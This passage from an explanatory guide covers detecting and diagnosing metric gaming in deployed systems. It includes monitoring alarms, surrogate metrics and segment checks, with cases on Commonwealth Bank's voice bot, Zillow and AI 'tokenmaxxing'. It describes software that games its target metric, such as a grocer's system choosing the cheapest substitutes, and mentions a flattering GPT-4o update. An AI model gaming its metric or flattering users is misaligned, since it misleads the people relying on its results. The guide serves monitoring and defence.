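The calculation so far assumes the outside team reached everyone in the sample. Suppose the team had to try 1,000 customers to get 400 answers. If the bot's labels were equally wrong for the 600 who didn't answer, the 64% estimate would still hold. If the gap among those 600 was only 10 points, perhaps because people with solved problems don't bother to pick up, the true figure would be 69%. If the gap was 30 points, say because frustrated people hang up, the true figure would be 57%. Both figures are outside the interval of 60% to 68%.

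If we assume nothing about the people who didn't answer, we can conclude only that between 26% and 86% of the 1,000 were served. More calls to willing customers would narrow the interval around the estimate, but the estimate itself may still be wrong.

The company can check part of this, because it knows the bot's label for everyone it tried to reach. If the bot marked 82% of all contacts resolved but only 70% of those that led to an answer, the two groups differ. The company can then calculate the error separately for "resolved" and "unresolved" contacts and weight each result by that group's share of all contacts. Mozer recommends borrowing this method, called post-stratification, from survey practice. Like the survey corrections described earlier, it misses any difference that the records don't show. To look for such differences, the team could pick 60 of the 600 at random and try much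 harder to reach them, for instance by calling in the evening or offering a small payment.

Comparing two periods is somewhat safer, because the bias cancels if non-response distorts both samples equally. But if angry customers become more willing to answer, the gap will appear to widen even though the bot hasn't changed. The company should keep the script, calling hours and number of attempts the same each time, and record the response rate.

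The company can also calculate how different the customers who didn't answer would have to be to overturn the finding. If 400 of 1,000 customers answered in each period and the gap grew by 7 points among them, it would have to have shrunk by nearly 5 points among the other 600. That could happen, but the company would need a reason to believe it.

### Tracking the relation as well as the levels

Comparing averages can miss a metric that has stopped carrying any information. Suppose the 400 calls had found 118 customers wrongly marked resolved and 46 wrongly marked unresolved. The correction would still be −18 points and the estimate still 64%. But the bot would mark served and unserved customers resolved at the same rate, so its labels would be no better than random ones for choosing which customers to call back.

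The scores can also stay correlated with real satisfaction while their levels are wrong. If a bot adds ten points to every predicted satisfaction score, the correlation doesn't change, but the average is ten points too high. A company therefore needs to watch both the levels and the correlation.

Jarmak treats it as an incident when a metric rises while its relation to independently judged quality weakens, even if no score has crossed a limit. This applies the idea behind the correlation-based definition of reward hacking. Jarmak recommends measuring the relation on a fixed reference sample, which for the support bot could be 500 recorded customer problems. Each new version of the bot works through the same problems, and people who can't see the bot's labels judge whether it solved them. If the company used only live contacts, the relation might change because different customers were calling,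 or because each version had selected the cases on which it was measured.

The company should choose the statistic before it sees the new results. The table below compares three reasonable choices, using the two samples of 400 and assuming that the share of contacts the bot marked resolved was the same in each sample as among all contacts.

| Statistic | First week | A quarter later | Change (95% interval) |
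|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between labels and answers | 0.52 | 0.42 | −0.10 (−0.21 to 0.01) |
| Share of "resolved" labels that were right | 75.6% | 70.5% | −5.2 points (−11.8 to 1.5) |
| Share of unserved customers marked resolved | 55.6% | 70.3% | +14.7 points (3.8 to 25.7) |

All three statistics moved in the wrong direction, but only the last interval excludes zero. Someone could therefore raise or avoid an alarm by choosing which row to report. Jarmak suggests error rates for yes-or-no judgements and a correlation for continuous scores, which would have favoured the last row here. The intervals matter as much as the choice of statistic, because a correlation from 400 cases varies by several hundredths between samples even when nothing has changed.

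A reference sample also becomes outdated. After a year, the 500 problems may include none about the company's newest product, and the relation could hold on the old problems but fail on current ones. Jarmak advises keeping the sample unchanged long enough to allow comparisons and reviewing separately whether it still resembles the live work. If it no longer does, the company should end the old series and start a new one instead of swapping individual problems. It should also repeat the measurement whenever optimisation pressure changes, such as after it installs a new model or starts choosing among more candidate versions.

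### An alarm for continuous checking

A quarterly comparison can leave a problem unnoticed for three months. Weekly checks can find it sooner but create many false alarms. If nothing is wrong and each weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is about 93%. Looking only for extreme weeks avoids these false alarms but misses small, lasting changes.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is an old solution from factory quality control. It adds up the evidence from successive weeks, so several slightly bad weeks can raise an alarm together. Suppose the outside team now phones 50 customers a week. The normal gap is 18 points, and the weekly standard error is about 6. The company wants to detect a widening of about 6 points. Each week it updates a running total:

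new total = old total + this week's gap − 18 − 3

If the result is negative, the total resets to zero. The 3 is an allowance for ordinary variation. The documentation for the statistics program JMP gives half the change to be detected as the default allowance. The company raises an alarm when the total exceeds 30, or five standard errors. In this invented series, the true gap widens after week 3.

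| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (points) | 16 | 22 | 14 | 28 | 22 | 30 | 20 | 26 | 32 |
| Running total | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 32 |

The alarm comes in week 9, although no single week reaches three standard errors above normal. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online textbook, gives an average of 465 samples between false alarms for a chart with these settings that detects changes in both directions. That is nearly nine years of weekly checks. This figure assumes that the company knows the normal gap exactly. If the normal gap is really 20 points and not 18, false alarms will be much more frequent, so making extra calls to measure the baseline is worthwhile.

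A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to reach. If the true gap has widened to 25 points, the total rises by 4 a week on average, so it takes about eight weeks to pass a threshold of 30 and about eleven to pass 42. *KAISEN* (2026) measured this trade-off on medical risk models, with 48 simulated runs at each threshold and a shift introduced halfway through each run. At the lowest threshold, the chart detected 41 of the 48 shifts after an average delay of 1.5 monitoring periods, but 11 runs had at least one false alarm. Doubling the threshold reduced the number of runs with false alarms to 3, but detections fell to 38 and the average delay rose to 2.9 periods.

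Small changes take disproportionately long to detect. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026), which uses a CUSUM to monitor the accuracy of companies that host AI models, shows that the delay is inversely proportional to the square of the drop in accuracy. A drop half as large takes about four times as long to detect. Only more or better observations can shorten the delay without adding false alarms.

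The chart can also update after every customer, so it can detect serious problems before the end of the week. In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) designed a chart to detect a 50% rise in the odds of a newborn scoring low on a standard health check. For the support bot, where 36% of customers normally go unserved, the same rise in the odds would take that share to about 46%. Each unserved customer would add ln(0.46/0.36), or about 0.24, to the total, and each served customer would subtract about 0.17.

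In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used the corrected estimate described above to build a different kind of alarm. After each batch of data, they calculate a lower limit for the system's average error rate since launch. The alarm goes off when that limit exceeds an upper limit for the original error rate by more than a set tolerance. The limits are wide enough to hold at every point in time at once, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen cap, 25% in most of their experiments. A CUSUM, by contrast, will always raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough.

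In one test, a language model began to receive harder questions at step 200. Each step supplied one question with a known answer and fifteen with answers guessed by another model. The average error rate passed the tolerated level at about step 280. Combining the known and guessed answers raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for the known answers alone. In a test on images, the combination reduced the delay from about 200 steps to 160, while a method without known answers raised no alarm during the test. The guesses helped more when they came from a stronger model, but still shortened the delay only modestly. Part of the delay comes from averaging the error rate over the whole period since launch, which lets a long good record hide a recent decline.

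Waiting for outcomes further delays detection. If a company learns only after 30 days whether a customer cancelled, even a perfect alarm will be 30 days late. A system's outputs can be monitored sooner. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study, used CUSUM charts to flag X-ray software that reported findings more or less often than expected. Such a chart can reveal a change in what the software reports, but not whether the reports are right.

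*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested this limit on about 590,000 card transactions, with artificial changes and simulated delays of 30 to 180 days in learning which transactions were fraudulent. Monitors without access to the outcomes detected every change that altered the transactions, but none that altered only which ones were fraudulent. No monitor could have detected those changes from the same information. Similarly, if customers stop finding a support bot's usual answers helpful but still ask the same questions and leave the chat in the same way, no one can detect the change from the bot's logs.

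There is little evidence on how well alarms work in real use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, of which 78 presented a monitoring method or tool. It found no formal evaluation for 45 of these, most of them vendors' pages and other material outside academic journals. Another 24 reported tests on stored data or in controlled settings, and only nine reported an evaluation in live production. Most sources concentrate on the model's inputs and outputs, and few use human feedback to detect problems. The review excluded methods tested only on benchmarks, so it is a better guide to the tools that companies use or can buy than to the whole research field.

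### When an early metric can stand for a later outcome

Sometimes the demand signal comes too late for the decision. A streaming service that has to choose between two feeds this week can't wait three months to see whether people renew, so it may compare first-week watch time instead. Medical researchers call such a stand-in a surrogate and have studied for decades when it is safe to use one.

*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) traces this literature to criteria that the statistician Ross Prentice published in 1989. The central criterion is that the surrogate must account for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so among people with the same surrogate value, the outcome must not depend on which treatment they received. For the streaming service, two people with the same first-week watch time must be equally likely to renew, whichever feed they had. The invented figures below show what happens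 when this holds and when it doesn't.

| Feed | Heavy watchers | Heavy watchers who renew | Light watchers who renew | All who renew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 40% | 90% | 60% | 72% |
| New, criterion holds | 50% | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| New, criterion fails | 50% | 80% | 54% | 67% |

In the last row, the new feed produces more heavy watchers, and heavy watchers renew more often than light ones, yet fewer people renew overall. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. It could happen if the new feed starts the next video automatically, which increases watch time but annoys everybody. A strong correlation between watch time and renewal doesn't rule this out, since the correlation is strong in every row.

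The best-known real case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) of the late 1980s. Doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats. Researchers first tested the drugs on survivors, then randomly assigned about 1,500 whose extra beats had been suppressed to either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The extra beats predicted death, but the drugs could also cause fatal heart rhythms, a harm that the count of extra beats did not reflect.

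Prentice's criterion is hard to verify in advance. The streaming service would need past experiments in which it recorded both watch time and renewal. Even then, comparing people with equal watch time would not be a randomised comparison, because the feed affected how much they watched. The criterion also applies to a particular treatment, so a surrogate that worked for ten earlier changes may fail for an eleventh that affects people in a new way, as autoplay might.

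The economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed a surrogate index in 2019 to make the criterion easier to meet. It combines several early measures, such as watch time, days active and searches. The service uses data from past users to build a model that predicts renewal from these measures, then applies it to everyone in a new experiment and compares the average prediction for the two groups. Several measures together are more likely than one to capture every way a feed affects renewal. The method still assumes that the measures capture all of these effects, and that early behaviour predicts renewal as it did among past users. An index based only on heavy and light watching under the old feed would predict 75% renewal for the new one, which is correct in the second row of the table and 8 points too high in the third.

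Amudala reports that researchers at Netflix tested such an index on 1,098 versions from 200 A/B tests. Conclusions from 14 days of data agreed with those from 63 days about 95% of the time. But of the versions Netflix would have launched based on the index, it would have launched only 79% based on the 63-day results. High overall agreement is easier to reach when many changes have no clear effect at either date, so the 79% is more useful for a team deciding what to launch. Sixty-three days is also fairly short for measuring whether people stay with a service.

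These results are encouraging for changes that people designed for ordinary reasons. They are weaker evidence about a system that searches for high values of the index, because the search will tend to find whatever the index fails to capture. One precaution is to let a random selection of experiments run for the full three months, including some with poor early results. Their outcomes can then correct the index, as the phone calls corrected the bot's labels.

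### Averages that hide failures in segments

An accurate average can hide a group for whom the metric is badly wrong. Suppose 8,000 of the support bot's 10,000 contacts are about bills and 2,000 are about technical faults. Gaps of 10 points for bills and 50 for faults would give the same overall gap of 18 points. A random sample of 400 would include about 80 customers with faults, enough to estimate their gap to within about 11 points. The company could find the problem with data it already has, but only if it looks at the two groups separately.

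Amudala proposes PROXIMA, a method that checks an early metric against past experiments in this way. It combines three measures into one score: how well the effects of changes on the metric correlate with their effects on the later outcome, how often the two effects have the same sign, and how often the metric points the wrong way within a group of users. For example, longer watch time might predict that new users will stay but mean that heavy users are tiring of the content.

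Amudala tested the method on 80 simulated A/B tests, 50 built from advertising data and 30 from a short-video service. For the best early metrics, the effect within a segment had the opposite sign to the overall later effect in 13% of advertising cases and 68% of video cases. Yet decisions based on those metrics matched decisions based on the later outcome in all 50 advertising tests and 29 of the 30 video tests. Taken at face value, these results mean a metric can lead to the right decision overall while misleading a team about many of the groups it serves.

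The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because a team that launched everything without looking at any metric would have made the right decision just as often. Amudala made the advertising tests by splitting one large trial into 50 parts, so they all tested the same treatment, and launching it was the right decision every time, judged by the later outcome. In the video data, launching was right in 29 of 30 tests.

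The 68% is also hard to interpret. PROXIMA compares a change's effect on the metric in one segment with its later effect on all users, not on that segment. If a change helps users overall but makes heavy users watch less and also leave, the metric correctly signals the harm to heavy users, but PROXIMA counts this as a failure. Some of the other reversals are probably due to chance, since the video data cover only 7,176 people in five segments and, as Amudala acknowledges, the method doesn't correct for testing many segments. A team can avoid both problems by choosing a few segments in advance, comparing the metric with the later outcome within each one, and reporting an uncertainty interval for the difference.

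## Finding the cause of a gap and deciding what to do

A gap like the one in the invented support bot example can widen because the system is gaming its metric, or because of a broken log, a new kind of customer or a reworded survey. These causes need different responses, so a team should look for the cause before changing the system, unless the harm is too urgent to leave that long.

### Ruling out faults in the records

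In an invented example, an online grocer uses software to pick substitutes for items that are out of stock. The software's target metric is the share of substitutes that customers keep. Each week an outside team texts a random sample of customers and asks whether they could use the substitute for what they had planned. Between March and June, the share kept rises from 87% to 89%, while the share that customers call usable falls from 77% to 74%, so the gap grows from 10 points to 15.

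It makes sense to check the records first, because this takes little effort and a recording fault can look exactly like gaming. This order is a judgement based on effort and has not been tested.

The grocer should first check that both figures cover the same cases. An order with ten substitutes counts ten times towards the share kept, but only once in a survey that asks one question per order. If large orders became more common, the gap between the two figures could widen even if the software chose substitutes as well as before. To test this, the grocer can match the records and recalculate both figures for the same substitutes. If the mismatch was the cause, the gap among matched cases will be about the same in March and June. Matched cases come only from people who answered the survey, so the grocer should also check that these customers keep about as many substitutes as everyone else.

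A changed definition usually produces a jump on a single date, in every shop and for every product. Suppose an engineer changed the metric in May to exclude substitutes that customers hand back to the driver. The share of substitutes kept would rise overnight, and applying the old definition to June's raw records would remove the rise.

Delays produce a different pattern, in which the metric looks best for the latest weeks and gets worse as records arrive. If customers hand back 5% of substitutes at the door and claim refunds on another 6% over the next fortnight, the share kept for that week will be 95% at first and 89% later. The grocer should therefore compare weeks at the same age, for example when each is 14 days old.

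When events are lost, records are missing from one part of the data. If an app update stops some phones from sending refund requests, the number of recorded requests falls only for those phones. Customers who can't claim in the app may call instead, in which case the company's accounts will show more refunds than the app's log.

### Changed customers and changed surveys

If the records are sound, the mix of customers may have changed. This would explain the grocer's whole gap if the figures by group were as follows.

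| Customers | Share of substitutes, March | Share of substitutes, June | Kept | Usable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 80% | 60% | 85% | 80% | 5 points |
| New | 20% | 40% | 95% | 65% | 30 points |

New customers keep nearly everything, perhaps because they don't know how to return items. Nothing changed within either group between March and June, but new customers' share of substitutes doubled. Weighting June's figures by March's customer mix brings the gap back to 10 points, which is the pattern to look for.

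This result rules out the latest version of the software as the cause, but it doesn't show that the metric is sound. The 30-point gap among new customers already existed in March and now affects twice as large a share of substitutes. The grocer should also find out why the customer mix changed. An advertising campaign might have brought in new customers. But if regulars left because of bad substitutes, the software helped to change the mix, and adjusting for the mix would hide that harm.

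The survey may be the cause. New wording, a different time of day or a gift voucher for answering can all change the results. If so, the answers shift when the survey changes, while complaints and repeat orders stay level. The most useful comparison is with shops where staff still choose substitutes by hand. If the answers fall as much there, the software is probably not the cause. Either the survey changed or something else affected both groups of shops, such as a shortage that left staff and software with worse choices.

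### Looking for gaming

Once the grocer has ruled out these causes, or worked out how many points of the gap each accounts for, it can look for gaming, starting wherever the share kept rose most. Suppose the largest rises are for items that cost less than a dollar. The grocer reads individual orders and finds that the software has begun to offer the cheapest item in the category. Few people bother to claim back 80 cents, so the share kept rises.

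When a system is gaming its metric, the metric rises most in cases where the demand signal is flat or falling, and the system has started to do something new in those cases, often just after someone retuned it. If customers also found more of the cheap substitutes usable, the software has improved there, and the grocer should look elsewhere for the cause of the gap.

Some of the largest rises will be due to luck, so the grocer can pick the cases using odd-numbered weeks and measure them in even-numbered weeks. Someone should also read a sample of these cases mixed with ordinary orders, without knowing which are which. The grocer can then test the explanation with a small experiment that forbids the cheapest-item rule in a random half of its shops. If the share kept goes down in those shops while the usable share goes up, the rule is at least part of the cause.

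### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

A dispute at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia shows why the early checks matter. According to the Finance Sector Union, the bank put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line in June 2025. iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles* describes a system that works out what callers want and passes them to a specialist where appropriate. In late July the bank decided it no longer needed 45 customer service roles. ITPro reports that the bank justified the decision by saying the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* gives the same figure, but as the union's account of what the bank had said.

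In *WIN*, the Finance Sector Union says its members reported that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. It says managers then admitted that they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for months.

The bank's account is narrower. Crozier (2025), in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. The statement includes no call figures and no mention of the bot failing. According to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), which summarises a newspaper report, the bank also conceded that workloads had increased.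 It offered the 45 people a choice of staying, moving to another role or leaving. Michael West Media's *Worker who lost job to chatbot confronts bank bosses* (2025) reports that one of them later told shareholders some of the jobs offered back were different.

Both claims about calls could be true. Suppose the bank received 50,000 calls a week before the bot and 53,000 afterwards. If the bank would have received 55,000 without the bot, the bot cut calls by 2,000 even though the total rose by 3,000. If the bank would have received 52,000, the bot added 1,000, perhaps because people it couldn't help rang again. The rise in the total is therefore not enough to tell whether the bot reduced calls.

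The bank could have shown this with a holdout, by sending a random tenth of customers straight to staff and comparing their number of calls per customer with the rest over the following weeks. Randomising by customer rather than by call would have kept each customer's repeat calls in the same group.

The two sides may also have been counting different things. "Calls" could mean all calls that arrive or only those that reach a person, and a bot that answers simple questions reduces only the second number. The calls that still reach staff may also take longer. The bank told iTnews that automating simple queries let its teams focus on complex ones. Staff could therefore have more work despite taking fewer calls. For example, 50,000 calls of six minutes each take 5,000 hours, while 48,000 calls of six and a half minutes each take 5,200.

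To decide on the redundancies, the bank needed to know how much work would be left for staff, not how many calls the bot had saved. The union's evidence of widespread overtime is more relevant, because it suggests there were too few staff, whatever the bot contributed. Even if correct, the reported saving looks small for 45 jobs. If all 45 people worked a 38-hour week, they provided 1,710 hours, or about 51 minutes for each of the 2,000 calls reportedly saved. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing that number of jobs. The union also had an interest in the outcome, and neither side's statement gives weekly call counts, so the dispute doesn't support a firm conclusion about the bot, though it does support one about the staffing decision.

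The bank has since automated much more. Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* reports that by May 2026 the bank's chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without help from an employee, and that hundreds of contractors had reportedly lost chat support jobs. A conversation can end without an employee's help because the customer got an answer or gave up, so this figure needs the same checks.

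### Zillow's home purchases

The US property site Zillow began buying homes in 2018 to repair and quickly resell. Software helped set its offers, and the company had to forecast each home's price three to six months ahead. Early in 2021 it was buying fewer homes than planned. The *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), filed by investors suing the company, puts its purchases at 1,856 homes in the first quarter, 3,805 in the second and 9,680 in the third. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow sold only 3,032 homes in the third quarter.

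On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for, and expected a further loss of $240 million to $265 million the next quarter.

The number of homes Zillow bought acted as a target metric. It stood for a supply of homes that buyers would pay enough for, and Zillow could raise it by offering owners more money. In August, executives told investors that customer demand was strong, but an owner who accepts a generous offer may want the money more than the service. Resale prices were a far more independent signal, though they arrived months after the purchase.

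The overpayment could come from forecast error, adverse selection or a deliberate push for volume. Adverse selection means that owners whose homes are worth less than the offer are more likely to accept it. Suppose the software values two houses at $400,000, but one is worth $380,000 and the other $420,000. At an offer of $400,000, only the owner of the less valuable house sells, and the company loses $20,000 although its valuations are right on average. If the company raises every offer by 5%, to $420,000, both owners sell. It buys twice as many houses and still loses an average of $20,000 on each. Because the loss per house is the same in both cases, the company has to identify the cause from other patterns.

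| Explanation | Pattern that would distinguish it |
|---|---|
| Forecast error | Homes whose owners refused an offer also sell for less than the forecast |
| Adverse selection | Refused homes sell for more than the software's valuation, accepted homes for less |
| Push for volume | Offers exceed the software's own valuation, and the shortfall starts when the extra payments do |

The evidence of forecast error is good. Zillow (2021) told analysts on its earnings call that it had aimed to keep the result on each home within 2 percentage points of breaking even. It gained 5.76 points in the second quarter and expected to lose 5 to 7 points in the fourth. The gain came largely from homes bought before the push for volume, so the forecasts had already missed widely in the other direction before that push. The finance chief said the models had lagged behind a rapid rise in prices, which then slowed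 sharply. This is the company's own explanation, and forecasting is easier to blame than a management decision. At least one competitor, Redfin, had begun making more cautious offers in March, according to Bloomberg Businessweek.

The evidence for adverse selection is indirect. Stanford GSB describes a study of companies that make instant offers on homes, using data from 2013 to 2018. A Columbia Business School piece by one of the study's researchers says a valuation error just above 5% can be enough to attract owners of problem homes. Zillow's public estimates had a median error of 6.9% for homes not already on the market, but the company used more than those estimates to set its offers, and the two error figures may not be comparable. *iBuyer vs Agent* (Zhang, Lu and Gui) points out that quick offers rely on what sellers report about their homes. Only about 10% of serious sellers who asked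 Zillow for an offer sold to it, so the homes it bought could have differed greatly from those it was asked to price. But low offers would also produce a low acceptance rate, and none of this evidence measures selection among the homes Zillow bought in 2021.

The push for volume has the most direct evidence, though much of it comes from one side of a lawsuit. An unnamed person told Bloomberg Businessweek that Zillow "turned up the dials" in the second quarter. The investors' complaint quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company's system automatically added as much as 7% to offers. *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022) sets out the allegation that these increases averaged 400 to 800 basis points between about the start of June and August. The court had to treat the allegations as true at that stage.

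Zillow's own statements support part of this. Its finance chief said on the earnings call that the company had decided to grow after its first-quarter performance. In a 2025 ruling, which Zillow (2026) reproduced in a filing to the US Supreme Court, an appeals court recorded the company's argument that it did not reveal its "manual overlays" until later in November 2021. That argument presupposes that Zillow used them. Neither court order decides whether Zillow misled investors.

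The alleged increases, 4% to 8% of the price, are about as large as the loss that Zillow expected on each home, but they may not have caused the whole loss. If the models lagged behind the market, Zillow needed some increase just to make a fair offer. How the company chose the size of the increase matters, because one calculated from recent valuation errors would have shrunk as price growth slowed, while one meant to reach a purchase target would have stayed until the target was met.

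The early signs of trouble were also ambiguous. Analysts at KeyBanc found that Zillow had listed two-thirds of the homes they examined for less than it had paid, at an average discount of 4.5%. But Bloomberg Businessweek attributes the discounts to Zillow's hurry to sell, so they may overstate how much it had overpaid. The median time that Zillow held a home rose from about 50 days in March to 84 in October. Zillow blamed the backlog on shortages of labour and supplies. The investors allege that it also cut what it paid for renovations, and that contractors then refused the work. Either way, Zillow bought homes faster than it could repair and sell them, so it relied on its forecasts for longer and errors in them became more costly. The forecast errors and the push to buy faster probably both contributed to the loss, but the public evidence doesn't show how much each added.

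### Choosing a response

The right response depends on the cause, how quickly harm is building up and what can safely replace the system.

| Response | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Harm is serious or hard to reverse, and the cause is still unknown | Earlier commitments continue, and people may need the service |
| Roll back | The gap began with a known change, and the earlier version worked acceptably | The earlier version may not suit today's customers or conditions |
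| Reduce optimisation pressure | The metric is still informative at moderate scores, but the gap grows with tuning | It gives up some real improvement |
| Repair the metric | The team has found a specific flaw | The system may find another one |
| Keep the metric for diagnosis only | Repairs keep failing, but the metric still helps to locate problems | Decisions need other evidence, which may be slow or expensive |

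A team doesn't have to be sure of the cause before pausing the software. Suppose the grocer would pay an extra $20,000 a week to have staff choose substitutes instead. If the software is gaming its metric, the grocer is losing $100,000 a week in future orders. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of gaming is above 20%. The calculation changes if the fallback is dangerous, as it might be for software that routes emergency calls.

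Pausing works best before the system has made many commitments. Zillow stopped signing new purchase contracts in October 2021, but it still had to buy the homes already under contract, which accounted for most of the further loss it expected. A company that buys, lends or hires automatically should know how many commitments it would still have to honour if it stopped today.

When a recent update is clearly responsible, the team can quickly roll it back, as OpenAI did with its overly flattering GPT-4o update. If the cause is less clear, the team can return a random half of users to the earlier version, which limits the harm and tests whether the update is responsible. It can also reverse a decision without removing the system. Commonwealth Bank withdrew the redundancies and did not need to switch off the bot to do so.

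The grocer could reduce optimisation pressure by choosing among fewer candidate versions, retuning less often or limiting how far each version may depart from the last. This suits cases where the early gains were real and later tuning spoiled them, as in the experiments on reward models. The team should use the demand signal to decide which earlier version to return to.

Repairing the metric makes sense when the team can describe its flaw. The grocer could count a substitute as a success only if the customer keeps it and it costs about as much as the item ordered. The grocer should test the new rule on orders that it did not use to design the rule, and start a new data series.

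If each repair leaves the software another way to inflate the share kept, the grocer can stop using that metric to tune the software, approve versions or set bonuses. It could still track the figure by shop, since a sudden drop might reveal a spoiled delivery. This works only if the metric no longer affects those decisions. If managers keep asking for it before each launch, people will keep trying to raise it.

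### Why a higher pass mark can make matters worse

When a team discovers bad versions passing its test, raising the pass mark helps if high scores mostly reflect good service, but makes the problem worse if gaming the test is the easiest way to get a very high score.

Suppose the grocer tests 200 candidate versions of its software. Of these, 180 search for good substitutes and 20 exploit the fact that people rarely return cheap items.

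| Pass mark (share kept) | Versions that choose well and pass | Versions that game and pass | Gaming share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54 | 16 | 23% |
| 95% | 4 | 12 | 75% |

The higher mark removes four of the gaming versions, but also 50 of the good ones. A version picked at random from those that pass is now three times as likely to be gaming the metric, so the test favours the behaviour the team wanted to prevent, even though it looks more demanding.

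This example keeps the candidates the same, but in practice a stricter mark also changes what people and software produce. If no honest method can get customers to keep 95% of substitutes, engineers who must reach 95% will either give up or look for a trick, and automated tuning will keep searching until it finds one. If the investors' allegations are right, Zillow's purchase target had a similar effect, because the quickest way to meet it was to pay more than the software's valuation.

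If the metric's errors are modest, normally distributed noise, a higher mark still helps. Before changing the mark, a team can check whether raising it would help by comparing the versions that scored between 90% and 95% with those that scored above 95%. The team tries each version on a random sample of orders and asks those customers whether they could use what they received. If the higher-scoring versions do no better, raising the mark will only reject more good versions.

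## Keeping the demand signal tied to what people want

The grocer's survey could expose a bad metric because nobody had tuned the software to the survey. That is no longer true once the grocer chooses versions of the software by their survey results. Suppose the grocer surveys 400 customers about each of 20 equally good versions, all of which pick substitutes that 75% of customers could use. Each result has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the best of the 20 will score about 79% on average, purely by chance. If the grocer repeats this every month, the winning scores will average about 79% even though the service hasn't improved.

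Surveying new customers about the winner brings its score back to about 75%, because the luck doesn't carry over. Surveying new customers doesn't help if the survey itself favours the winner. Suppose the survey goes out an hour after delivery, before most people have cooked. A version that favours familiar brands may then get better answers even though customers cook no more dinners, and it will do so again in every new sample.

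Rewards and automated answers can also distort the survey. Drivers who earn a bonus for good answers will ask customers to say yes. If each answer earns a voucher, someone may write a program to submit a thousand of them.

### Tokenmaxxing

In 2026, several large technology companies made a demand signal less reliable by rewarding it. They had given their staff AI tools and wanted to know whether the staff found them useful. Usage was an obvious sign, since people seldom keep using an optional tool that doesn't help them. It is usually measured in tokens, which are fragments of text averaging about four characters. Some companies began ranking employees by the tokens they used, and some employees then used tokens just to raise their rank, a practice that became known as tokenmaxxing.

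A Meta employee built a leaderboard of token use called Claudeonomics, named after Anthropic's Claude models. It covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". It went offline two days after the news site The Information reported on it on 6 April. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that Meta's staff had used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that the top user had used 281 billion.

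Those totals don't show whether the work was useful. The Star's *More! More! More! Tech workers max out their AI use* (2026), a reprinted New York Times column, quotes an AI entrepreneur's estimate that one agent (a program that carries out tasks unsupervised) running continuously uses 700 million tokens a week. At that rate, the average Meta employee used about a quarter as many tokens as one agent, and the top user about as many as 90 agents. The cost is also uncertain. Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, estimates the cost at $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, or perhaps a little over $100 million after discounts. At the $5 per million tokens that Munis uses, it would be $300 million.

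Engineers also told Orosz how the tokens were used. Those at Meta described agents that ran up huge token counts for little or no result. A Microsoft engineer admitted to asking AI questions whose answers were in the documentation, and to having it build features only to throw them away. The engineer didn't want to top a ranking, but feared being seen as using too little AI. Salesforce showed its engineers a minimum expected spend and let them look up their colleagues' spending, and many aimed slightly above the average, which pushed the average up. If everyone spent 5% more than last week's average, spending would more than triple in six months without anyone finding the tools more useful.

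The Financial Times made Amazon's case public on 12 May in *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*. Amazon wanted over 80% of its developers to use AI every week and had begun tracking tokens on internal leaderboards. Employees said that some colleagues were using MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents, to run unnecessary tasks and increase their token counts. At the end of May, Amazon switched off a leaderboard called Kirorank. Human Resources Director's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'* reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that the leaderboard was well intended but had pushed up costs, and asked them not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

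Both companies disputed parts of this story. Meta said the employee had taken Claudeonomics down voluntarily, and the notice on the site cited the sharing of its data outside the company. Amazon called Kirorank an unofficial test version built by a group of employees, and Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI* quotes a spokesperson saying it "was never intended to promote the use of AI for usage's sake". But the internal announcement said Kirorank was closing because it had achieved its goal of encouraging staff to use AI. Employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost.

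Amazon had also told staff that token counts would not affect their evaluations. But Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) reports that one employee admitted to cheating after a manager said in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough. Amazon may have had no formal rule while individual managers still paid attention to the numbers. Employees' beliefs about their managers affected the signal more than the official policy did.

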